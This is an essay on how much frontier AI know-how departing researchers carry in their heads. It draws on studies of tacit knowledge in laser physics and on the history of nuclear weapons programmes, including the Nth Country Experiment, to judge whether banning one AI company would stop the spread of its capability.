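# How much frontier AI capability travels in researchers' heads

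## What a frontier model takes, and which part of it people carry

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models by training very large neural networks on enormous collections of text and other data. If a government barred one of these companies from frontier work, or merged it into a joint international project, the company would lose its machines and files, but its researchers could still take jobs elsewhere. If they could rebuild the capability on a new employer's chips, the ban would have spread the capability to other organizations instead of ending it. The likelihood of this depends on how much of the ability to build a frontier model people carry in their heads, and on how much everyone else could learn without them.

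### The inputs, and what a leaver can take

Five things go into a frontier model: compute, data, code, weights and know-how. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs models and lets researchers test ideas. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Data is the text, images and human feedback the model learns from. Code is the software that filters the data, spreads the training over thousands of chips and measures the result. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they make up the finished model. Strictly, they are a product of training, but a team that has them can skip most of the work and build on them. Know-how is what the staff know about doing all this well.

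A researcher who resigns cannot take the chips. Code, weights and cleaned data are files that the researcher could copy, but the company owns them and copying them would be theft. Much of the raw data is public on the web, so anyone can collect it again. Only know-how leaves with the researcher by default. An employer has no claim on a person's general skill, but a specific unpublished method usually remains a trade secret even if the researcher holds it only in memory, although no court can make them forget it.

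### Four kinds of know-how

The word covers several things that spread in quite different ways.

A remembered secret is unpublished explicit knowledge (the kind people can put into documents, code or diagrams) that someone carries in memory. Examples include the exact proportions of a training data set and a list of promising ideas that a laboratory tried and dropped. A person can pass on such a secret in a single conversation, without changing jobs.

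People gain tacit knowledge through practice, and they have not fully written it down and perhaps could not. It moves with them when they move, or passes to learners who work beside them for long enough.

Team knowledge is know-how spread across a group's members and routines, so no one person has all of it. At a laboratory, one group may run pretraining, the first, large training run on general data. Another may run post-training, the later training that shapes reasoning and behaviour, and others manage the data and the chips. Someone who leaves takes only part of this knowledge. A dozen people who have worked together should take more of it than a dozen strangers from the same company, because they also bring their division of labour.

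Knowledge of feasibility is knowing that something can be done without knowing how. An announcement is enough to spread it, without any researcher leaving. It tells a struggling team whether to carry on. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) quotes a physicist whose laboratory regularly tried to build helium-neon lasers. Lining one up took so much patience that nobody who doubted the laser could work would have persisted. "Once you know it will go you can do it," the physicist said. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that nuclear weapons designers after 1945 had the same advantage over the first ones.

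### Tacit knowledge, from bicycles to lasers

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained the idea with the example of a cyclist, who can stay upright without being able to say how, even while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi thought the same was true of much expert judgement. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but students cannot use the list until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher. Teachers can pass on a skill without putting all of it into words, Polanyi argued, because pupils use intelligent effort to close the gap that instruction always leaves. In closing it, they discover what the teacher could not tell them. Polanyi allowed that the tacit part can shrink. A motion study can identify some of the movements in a skill, though practising them one by one does not teach the knack of combining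 them.

Polanyi had a political interest in claiming that some knowledge is too personal for any state to possess. As Dennis recounts, he feared state control of science, and the claim made a good argument against central planning. So it helps that others have studied how laboratories learn.

The best-known such study is Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974). A TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, which many physicists had thought impossible. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it early in 1970. Most British physicists first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist*. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. The device was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone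 who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve such links, including those inside North America, and four of them involved a person moving for a longer stay. Go-betweens were no use, and respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built a laser. One American laboratory had an unusually full article to work from, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but still began by telephoning the people who wrote it.

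Written accounts failed partly because the builders did not know which features mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group could not manage the machining. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Secrecy was also part of the trouble. University groups were competing, so they answered questions without volunteering anything, and they published enough to prove that they had succeeded but too little for others to follow. Collins suspected an unwritten rule that visitors could remember what they saw but not photograph it.

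The study supports a weaker claim than the one it is often cited for, that science cannot travel on paper. It covered only seven laboratories, and Collins conceded that a new experimental device suited the thesis unusually well. Contact was not strictly necessary either, since without it a British government laboratory and a French one came within about six months of the Canadians on the more advanced version of the laser. It is also impossible to tell from the interviews whether the physicists were unable to explain something or chose not to.

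Collins later took up that last problem in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, which divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person acquires it only by living or working in that group; fluent use of a language is the standard case. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins wrote that relational knowledge stays tacit "for no deep reason": somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was relational. To the learner it feels exactly like the deeper kinds, because all three can be learned only by spending time with someone who has them.

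A well-known example comes from Iran's centrifuge programme. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that a significant number of the machines broke apart because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. The engineers worked this out themselves, but only after losing those centrifuges and probably some weeks. A one-sentence instruction to wear fabric gloves would have prevented the failures.

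Collins's relational kind thus includes remembered secrets. It is better to treat secrets separately when asking what a departing researcher carries, because a researcher can tell a competitor a secret over dinner, while an expert who does not know which habits matter can pass them on only by working. The time this takes varies and can be surprisingly short. Physicists in Moscow had claimed for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, and no Western laboratory could match their measurements. Collins followed a Glasgow group that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Moscow physicist in its own laboratory for a week, without success. The physicist returned in June 1999, and after another week, including about 90 hours at the bench, they had the result. The Glasgow group had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to save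 the best vacuum for the final run. Most importantly, it had learned to keep varying the set-up for days before believing a disappointing number. A member of the group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Tacit knowledge also doesn't stay tacit forever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make the reaction work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it.

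### The same distinctions in model training

Choosing a data mixture means deciding how much web text, computer code and mathematics to include, in which languages, and how often to repeat the best sources. The final percentages are a secret that is easy to memorize, but they are right for only one model of one size. To find new percentages for the next model, a researcher has to judge which weaknesses come from the data, a skill learned by training several models and studying closely what went wrong.

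Diagnosing an unstable training run is closer to the bedside diagnosis Polanyi described. While a model trains, engineers watch its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the data. The loss should fall, but sometimes it jumps, perhaps because of a batch of corrupt data, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that is too high, or a failing chip. Each cause needs a different remedy, and thousands of chips may be doing useless work while the team decides which to try. A manual can list the causes, but an engineer who has seen many such episodes can often guess the right one from the shape of the loss curve.

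A frontier model also takes judgement about which results from small experiments will hold at scale. Developers cannot afford to try every idea on a full-sized model, so they test ideas on small ones and predict which will still work. Experts have got this wrong. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas for how a model improves with size, data and compute, and concluded that most additional compute should go into bigger models and comparatively little into more data. Two years later a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced the error to the small size of the original models and to details such as leaving some of the parameters out of the count. The two recipes perform almost alike at small scale, and the difference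 becomes clear only in larger runs.

Seemingly trivial settings can also mislead researchers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that lowering the learning rate more smoothly during training often raised an image-recognition model's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in its final performance. Good ideas also interfere with one another. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but using all of them together gave a 7.9-fold saving. Someone who remembers all of a laboratory's tricks still has to know which ones work together.

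### Compute and compute efficiency

A simple formula shows where know-how enters:

effective compute = compute × compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A team that needs half as much compute as its rival for the same result is twice as efficient, which has the same effect on that task as having twice the chips. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in compute by a 25-fold increase in efficiency to estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018.

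*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) turns the same idea into a quantity that can be estimated from test scores. It converts the share of questions a model answers correctly into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and finds that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.79. If a developer's models score higher by an amount *ν* than their compute and release date predict, the advantage is equivalent to multiplying the developer's compute by 10 to the power *ν*/0.79. For example, a developer whose models score 0.79 higher than predicted can match an ordinary developer's results with a tenth of the compute.

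Know-how acts mainly on compute efficiency. Better data mixtures, fewer ruined runs and better bets on small experiments all raise the capability gained per FLOP. Know-how also increases the compute term itself, because engineers who are good at writing low-level chip programs, scheduling work and keeping chips usefully busy get more useful FLOP from the same hardware. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) places these factors between the abstract computation that a training run needs and the hardware, power and time that a developer uses to get it.

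The value of a departing researcher's know-how also depends on where they go. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller refinements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at any size, but together these cut compute by less than a factor of ten. If newer and unpublished methods behave like the transformer, a researcher who takes them to a company with few chips will get much less out of them than the old employer did.

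Know-how also loses value with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Researchers who left a year ago and had learned nothing since would need roughly six times as much compute as their former colleagues to build an equally capable model. In practice they would read papers and hire people, so the real handicap is smaller.

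### What a fair test would need

To find out what people contribute, one would give several teams the same compute, data, code, money, published literature and start date, and vary only whether they include former staff from a leading laboratory. One would then measure the months and compute each team needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues do this with software by changing one component, holding the rest constant and recording the compute needed to reach a set loss. A good experiment would also vary the number of former laboratory staff, since one person carries a very different share of team knowledge from an intact group of thirty. It would have to run near frontier scale, because small runs would not reveal the value of know-how that helps only in large ones.

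Real cases fall well short of this. Famous researchers attract investors, whose money buys chips, so a company such as Mistral, founded by people from Meta and Google DeepMind, gains talent and compute together, and their effects are hard to separate. Sensible researchers also pick employers that were likely to succeed anyway. China's DeepSeek came close to the frontier without recruits from leading labs, which shows that such recruits are not indispensable but not how much sooner the team would have got there with them. Even the developer advantage that Mertens and colleagues estimate mixes engineering skill with better data sets and stronger "teacher" models, whose outputs help to train new ones.

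The sapphire measurements came closer to a fair test than most, because the same group used the same apparatus before and after the visitor's help, but the crystal changed. The one that the Moscow physicist left behind in 1998 turned out to be poorer than he had said, and he brought a different one in 1999. The Glasgow group could be sure that the technique had made the difference only because an American-grown crystal then gave a similar result.

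## What the spread of nuclear weapons shows about tacit knowledge

By the mid-1990s, eight countries besides the United States had built nuclear weapons or could build them, and Iraq had tried for about fifteen years and failed. They started with very different kinds of help. The Soviet Union had stolen documents, Britain had people who had worked on the first bomb, and France had neither a design nor any designers. If newcomers need experienced people most, these histories should show it.

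MacKenzie and Spinardi, two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the best-known study of this question. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that weapons design depends heavily on knowledge that people hold in their heads and that isn't in documents. It also argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. The book version, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, bases the argument on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with designers, and the record of later programmes.

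### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943 with most of the physics it needed. The introductory lectures for its first recruits covered the idea of the bomb and a good deal of quantitative detail. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join because he thought the rest would be easy once the factories had made enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

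Comparing Oppenheimer's six with the 3,000 exaggerates the mistake, because he was counting only theorists and the laboratory later took on plutonium purification. But the staff still grew to almost eighty times the number in Manley's plan. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the growth to engineering that the physicists had thought trivial. The physicists had expected to get one major component from the armed forces, but ended up designing it themselves. They also had to learn to shape metals that nobody had handled in quantity, and to make explosive charges far more precise than any military or mining use had ever required.

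Some of what they lacked was clearly tacit knowledge. When the work moved into the physics of fluids and shock waves, a very talented group progressed slowly because its approach was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience of such problems, got the work moving again. Most of the simple intuitions that gave the group a physical understanding reportedly came from conversations with him.

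The worst setback, though, came from a missing fact. In the spring of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples the laboratory had studied earlier, and Oppenheimer's staff had to abandon one of their designs. Anyone who later read the result could avoid the mistake. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering more generally, and that historians had not examined the records with this question in mind. Los Alamos is therefore good evidence that building a bomb took more than physics, but weaker evidence that the other knowledge it required was tacit.

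### What the designers said about their own work

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore. By the late 1980s the designers had written down an enormous amount, including simulation programs, called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines. They had also always had the fastest computers in the world. Yet none of the interviewees trusted the codes alone. One said the codes explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the energy released in the test came within 25 per cent of it.

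They filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to believe and which small changes would matter. One designer had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy.

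Designers also relied on each other's judgement. Younger designers brought their simulation results to senior colleagues for review, and one told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test. A designer who left would have remembered many such reviews but could no longer have consulted the reviewers. The factories also relied on the designers, to decide whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered. Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

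The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961. Several senior people left the laboratories towards the end of this period, and interviewees remembered the younger staff coming to believe that the computer codes were simply true. After testing resumed, an underground shot showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing would affect many of their weapons. The laboratories lost people and tests at the same time, so the episode can't separate the two effects, but it does show how confident a team can become when it can't check its models against tests.

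The designers had a motive to overstate the importance of judgement. Their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban would be harder to justify if only testing could train designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have gained by claiming that the codes were enough. This is a fair reply, but a stronger objection is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly tuned weapons, in which a small error can ruin the performance. A new nuclear state would start with a simpler design, which tolerates more error. Five to ten years is therefore how long it took to learn to advance the state of the art, and a beginner aiming for something cruder might need much less.

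### Programmes that began with documents, people or neither

A country with fissile material (the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs) and a good description of a working weapon should have found the rest straightforward if documents were enough, but would have had to nearly reinvent the weapon to copy it if tacit knowledge mattered. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi. Livermore is listed with the national programmes because it was also a new team trying to learn what Los Alamos already knew.

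| Programme | What it had from an earlier programme | Work began | First successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Los Alamos) | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb, but nobody who had worked on it | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | More than twenty Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory | 1947 | 1952 |
| Livermore | Los Alamos's documents, American fissile material and a few experienced staff | 1952 | 1955 |
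| France | No design and no designers | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, but very little on weapon design | about 1955 | 1964 |
| Pakistan | Reportedly a complete Chinese design that had already worked | about 1974 | None by 1995, though probably able to build a bomb |
| Iraq | Published literature and equipment bought abroad | mid-1970s | None by 1991 |

Livermore opened in September 1952. Staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written, but only a small minority had ever designed a weapon. The core was about forty people from Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists who had just finished their doctorates. The first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were fizzles, and one was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test the next year released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March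 1955.

Dennis treats these failures as a striking example of what happens to capable people without the relevant experience, but the example is less clear than that, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying out an unusual material in the hope of making weapons smaller. The overseas programmes, most of which had less contact with experienced designers than Livermore did, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their own thesis. Money may be part of the explanation. A country that has spent years producing enough material for one bomb will check everything before using it, whereas Livermore could draw on the national stock and take more risks. Livermore's history is more useful for showing how long the work can take. Even with the material supplied and access to the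 documents, a mostly inexperienced group needed two and a half years to get a design to work.

### The Soviet Union and Britain

The Soviet bomb project came closest to testing whether documents alone are enough to build a bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper account of their research. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the wartime spies, estimates that he and other spies supplied about 10,000 pages in total. Two spies supplied the bomb design, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not American disinformation. Five days after Hiroshima, the Americans also published the Smyth Report, an official history of their project, which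 Soviet engineers used as a checklist and a primer.

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had already begun his own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing several times that number. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite his recollection that the Soviet team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Manufacturing was the hardest part, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to run it. The finished bomb differed from the American one only in minor ways. It took four years from the arrival of the papers, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

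The papers did help. Los Alamos had pursued several approaches in parallel because nobody knew which would work, and the Soviet team could drop some of them. The stolen design was also for a plutonium bomb, which helped with a shortage of good ore. The United States and its allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, and the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was better suited to making plutonium than to the simpler uranium bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the country could have built one within a few years without it. The project's leaders had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed, so some of the repeated work may have been done to check the stolen information.

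Britain had both documents and people. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked across the divisions of Los Alamos, several in central roles. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the British had agreed to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was particularly helpful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of what Los Alamos had done and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers away with him.

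The veterans could list the components of the bomb and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make it. Their knowledge of working with plutonium was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make the vessels for melting it. The British had to repeat the experiments whose numerical results had stayed in America. In 1944 planners had imagined a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British bomb, which took five years, also differed from the American one. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled bomb, so they changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951, and each change caused new problems.

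So the Soviet team, which had documents, took four years, and the British team, which had both documents and veterans, took five. This doesn't show that the veterans were worthless, because the projects differed in other ways. Stalin gave the Soviet project absolute priority, while other parts of the British state refused to release skilled staff. Britain spent less on producing fissile material, and bomb designers without plutonium have to wait, however much they know. The redesigns also took time that a faithful copy would not have. Fuchs supplied information to both projects, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of documents from the effect of people.

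France may be a better comparison for Britain than the Soviet Union is. It was similar in size, and its scientists who had joined the American wartime effort had worked on producing fissile material, not on designing bombs. By 1957 the French project employed more than 750 people, not counting those making plutonium, and that number tripled within two years. France also took five years, but it started later, when more was public and the British test had shown that a medium-sized power could build a bomb, so the veterans may still have saved Britain some time. They may also have saved labour, since Britain's weapons staff in 1952 was about a third the size of the wartime technical staff at Los Alamos, although the two counts cover different kinds of work. These cases can rule out only a very large effect, in which twenty-odd experienced people would have let Britain skip most of the work.

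That should not be surprising, because together they held only a small part of the team's knowledge. They made up less than one per cent of Los Alamos's technical staff, came from many different divisions, and had left much of the manufacturing to others.

### China, Pakistan and Iraq

China's bomb programme shows how much it matters whether experienced people are willing to talk. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb, then broke the promise. It did train thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supply a reactor, but the Chinese remembered its weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the two designers in China went home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers from which the Chinese recovered some useful data. The programme took about nine years and involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect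 for uranium.

Pakistan seems to have received more than the Soviet Union did. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a successfully tested warhead, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and thinks China's gift did little to speed Pakistan up. Both accounts rely on officials and journalists, and one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources privately questioned the story.

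Iraq's nuclear programme tested whether a country could buy equipment to make up for missing tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the term "black box" for equipment that incorporates skills people once needed themselves. Iraq bought a great deal of this equipment, including furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs relevant to weapons design. It also had plenty of money, a large technical workforce and a thorough collection of the published literature. Inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War found at least five designs, but no finished, practical one. Each design was better than the last, though a leading American designer considered them all primitive. One assessment called the lack of skilled personnel the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel".

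Iraq had other problems too. Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981 pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, a harder way to get bomb material. Iraq also wanted a weapon small enough for a missile, so it could not use a bulky design that tolerated more error. A shortage of experienced people probably slowed the Iraqis, but nobody can say whether it delayed them by two years or ten.

### What the dates leave out

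MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate from the record how long design takes. Every programme in the table except Livermore's had to make its fissile material while designing its weapon, and the material usually took far more money and labour. (A later American exercise, the Nth Country Experiment, avoided this problem by asking inexperienced physicists for a design on paper only.) How long a programme took also depended on how urgently the government wanted the bomb and on the skills and equipment already available in the country's industry.

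Later programmes also knew that the task was possible. Before 1945, Soviet and German leaders were not convinced that a bomb was worth what America was spending on it. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research effort into a national priority. Later programmes could also skip some dead ends, but they still took longer. This is one of the stronger points in favour of the tacit knowledge thesis, though poorer industry would produce the same pattern.

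A country can also learn the relevant skills without hiring a bomb designer. Reactor engineers learn to handle and machine nuclear materials. Makers of armour-piercing shells learn to shape explosions, and both Khariton and one of the British scientists at Los Alamos had worked on conventional explosives before they worked on nuclear bombs. South African scientists learned from Western colleagues in the 1950s, when the United States was promoting peaceful nuclear technology. Carrigan describes their exposure to work in European and American laboratories. South Africa later built a bomb with a relatively small programme, using the simpler of the two wartime designs.

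Finally, the second step, from atomic bomb to hydrogen bomb, was often quicker than the first. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France, at eight, was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for the hydrogen bomb, since their interviewees trusted the calculations more for that part of the weapon. American doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb could work, and opposition to building it, also held the United States back. Another possible reason, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis better, is that by the time a country attempted a hydrogen bomb, it had an experienced team that had already gained tacit knowledge from building the atomic bomb.

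### Slower, but not stopped

Dennis concludes from the same history that a country without the relevant tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, spend more and take longer, but will be hard to stop if it has money, time, a civil nuclear programme and the will. He calls the missing knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He finds the same pattern with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Despite the many papers published by its inventor's group at Berkeley, other laboratories had great trouble building one without someone from that group. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success, whereas companies today simply buy accelerators.

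This makes Dennis sceptical of complete bomb kits, such as the one the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised to Libya. Nobody in Libya could have used it without lasting help from the supplier. He is less sceptical of hiring a specialist. Dennis thinks Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about one difficult component. He notes that the United States had set up programmes after the Cold War to stop such people from selling their skills. Iran might have managed without him, so the case cannot show how much time he saved.

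The uninvention argument extends Dennis's point over a much longer period. Skills decay when nobody practises them, and the people who have them retire and die. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine a break of perhaps two generations, after which even a government with complete records would need considerable effort to build a bomb again. They think it would still be possible, because everyone would know that the bomb had worked before. They hope rebuilding would take long enough for intelligence agencies to notice the attempt. American intelligence detected South Africa's covert programme even though it was small.

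Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, distinguishes between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making a technology but keeps the people, materials and organizations, so it can easily start again. In strong decline, these have scattered or disappeared, and starting again is very hard. Ritchie sees the beginnings of weak decline in the American weapons complex of the 1990s, which the government then acted to reverse. Almost nothing disappears completely at first, so the difficulty of starting again depends heavily on how much time has passed.

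A ban on one AI company would not meet these conditions, because uninvention requires that people stop practising. If the company's researchers moved to rivals and went on training models, they would keep their skills and pass them on to new colleagues. Only a ban that covered the whole field and lasted for years would start the kind of decay MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

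In both nuclear weapons design and frontier AI, the people who matter most have learned from experiments that few others can afford. Weapons designers had computer codes and non-nuclear trials, but full tests were expensive and rare, and the results regularly surprised them. AI researchers have small training runs, which can mislead them about large ones. In one respect the designers' testimony fits AI better than nuclear proliferation, because frontier AI laboratories always push their designs to the limit. The weapons designers had done the same with mature designs, so their experience was a doubtful guide for a country that wanted only a crude bomb. But a frontier AI laboratory can run thousands of small experiments in the time a weapons laboratory needed to prepare one explosion, so its apprenticeships are probably a good deal shorter than ten years.

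*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* identifies research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, as the part of AI know-how that spies would find hardest to steal. A rival could get it by bringing people over. The Soviet Union did this with some of its spies but then found it hard to trust them, a problem that an ordinary company hiring from a competitor doesn't have. According to the paper, stolen ideas about algorithms should matter less if the scaling hypothesis is right, meaning that existing methods will produce far more powerful AI given enough compute. However, the Western attempt to corner uranium might have delayed the Soviet Union much longer if the Soviets had not also obtained the plutonium design. Similarly, a restriction on chips could be somewhat less effective if researchers who know how to manage with fewer of them are free to move.

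The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on manufacture. Much of what the British and Soviet teams had to relearn was how to cast, machine and assemble difficult materials, and no two bombs made to the same drawings were quite identical. Much of an AI developer's work ends up as software, which anyone with access can copy exactly. Much of the know-how is also easier to carry than a bomb factory's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes the techniques behind AI progress as often compact, widely applicable and easy to pass on. Experts consulted for the study worried about employees giving information away in conversation or at conferences. That description fits remembered secrets better than judgement, and the study does not estimate how much of a laboratory's advantage comes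 from each. But if much of the advantage is compact, a handful of departing employees could take a larger share of it than Britain's twenty veterans took from Los Alamos.

The nuclear record also has no case of a country hiring a large part of another country's design team, with its leaders and working habits intact, and giving it all the material it needed. Something close to that could happen if a government closed a leading AI company. Governments worked hard to keep nuclear designers from changing sides, and most programmes had to learn without them. Britain is the nearest case, but its veterans were few, scattered through the laboratory and short of plutonium.

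Delay also matters more in AI. A bomb built to the 1945 design was just as destructive in 1949, so a programme that finished four years late still achieved its aim. AI know-how goes out of date much faster, so a team that took four years to reproduce today's best model would have a useful system but be far behind the frontier.

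## Weapons work that succeeded without experienced people

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, in which it asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design an atomic bomb using only public information. Unlike the national programmes, the experiment assumed the bomb material was available and tested only the design. It is the nearest thing to a controlled test in the nuclear record and, together with a later study of uranium enrichment, the best evidence that newcomers can manage without experienced people.

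### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about an unknown "Nth" country getting the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore set up a project to find out whether a small country could produce a credible weapon design without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified government documents, has published the project's redacted records.

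The first two recruits were David Dobson, from Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), Livermore chose them for their ignorance of nuclear weapons. They could read anything in the open literature, which had grown greatly since 1945, partly because the United States was sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. They could also use Livermore's computers and get unclassified technical help.

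They could not carry out nuclear tests, so they described each test they wanted to run in detail on paper. An intermediary passed the description to weapons designers whose names they didn't know, and the designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. All contact with the supervising committee was in writing too, because the managers feared that a surprised look would reveal something.

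Livermore had planned on one year, but the work took almost three. Much of it was part-time, and the total came to about three person-years. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies to present their work, but nobody told them whether the bomb would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it.

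The minimum effort may be less than three person-years. The team picked the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers of the project remarked that a real Nth country's government might have cared more about quick results.

### What the experiment leaves out

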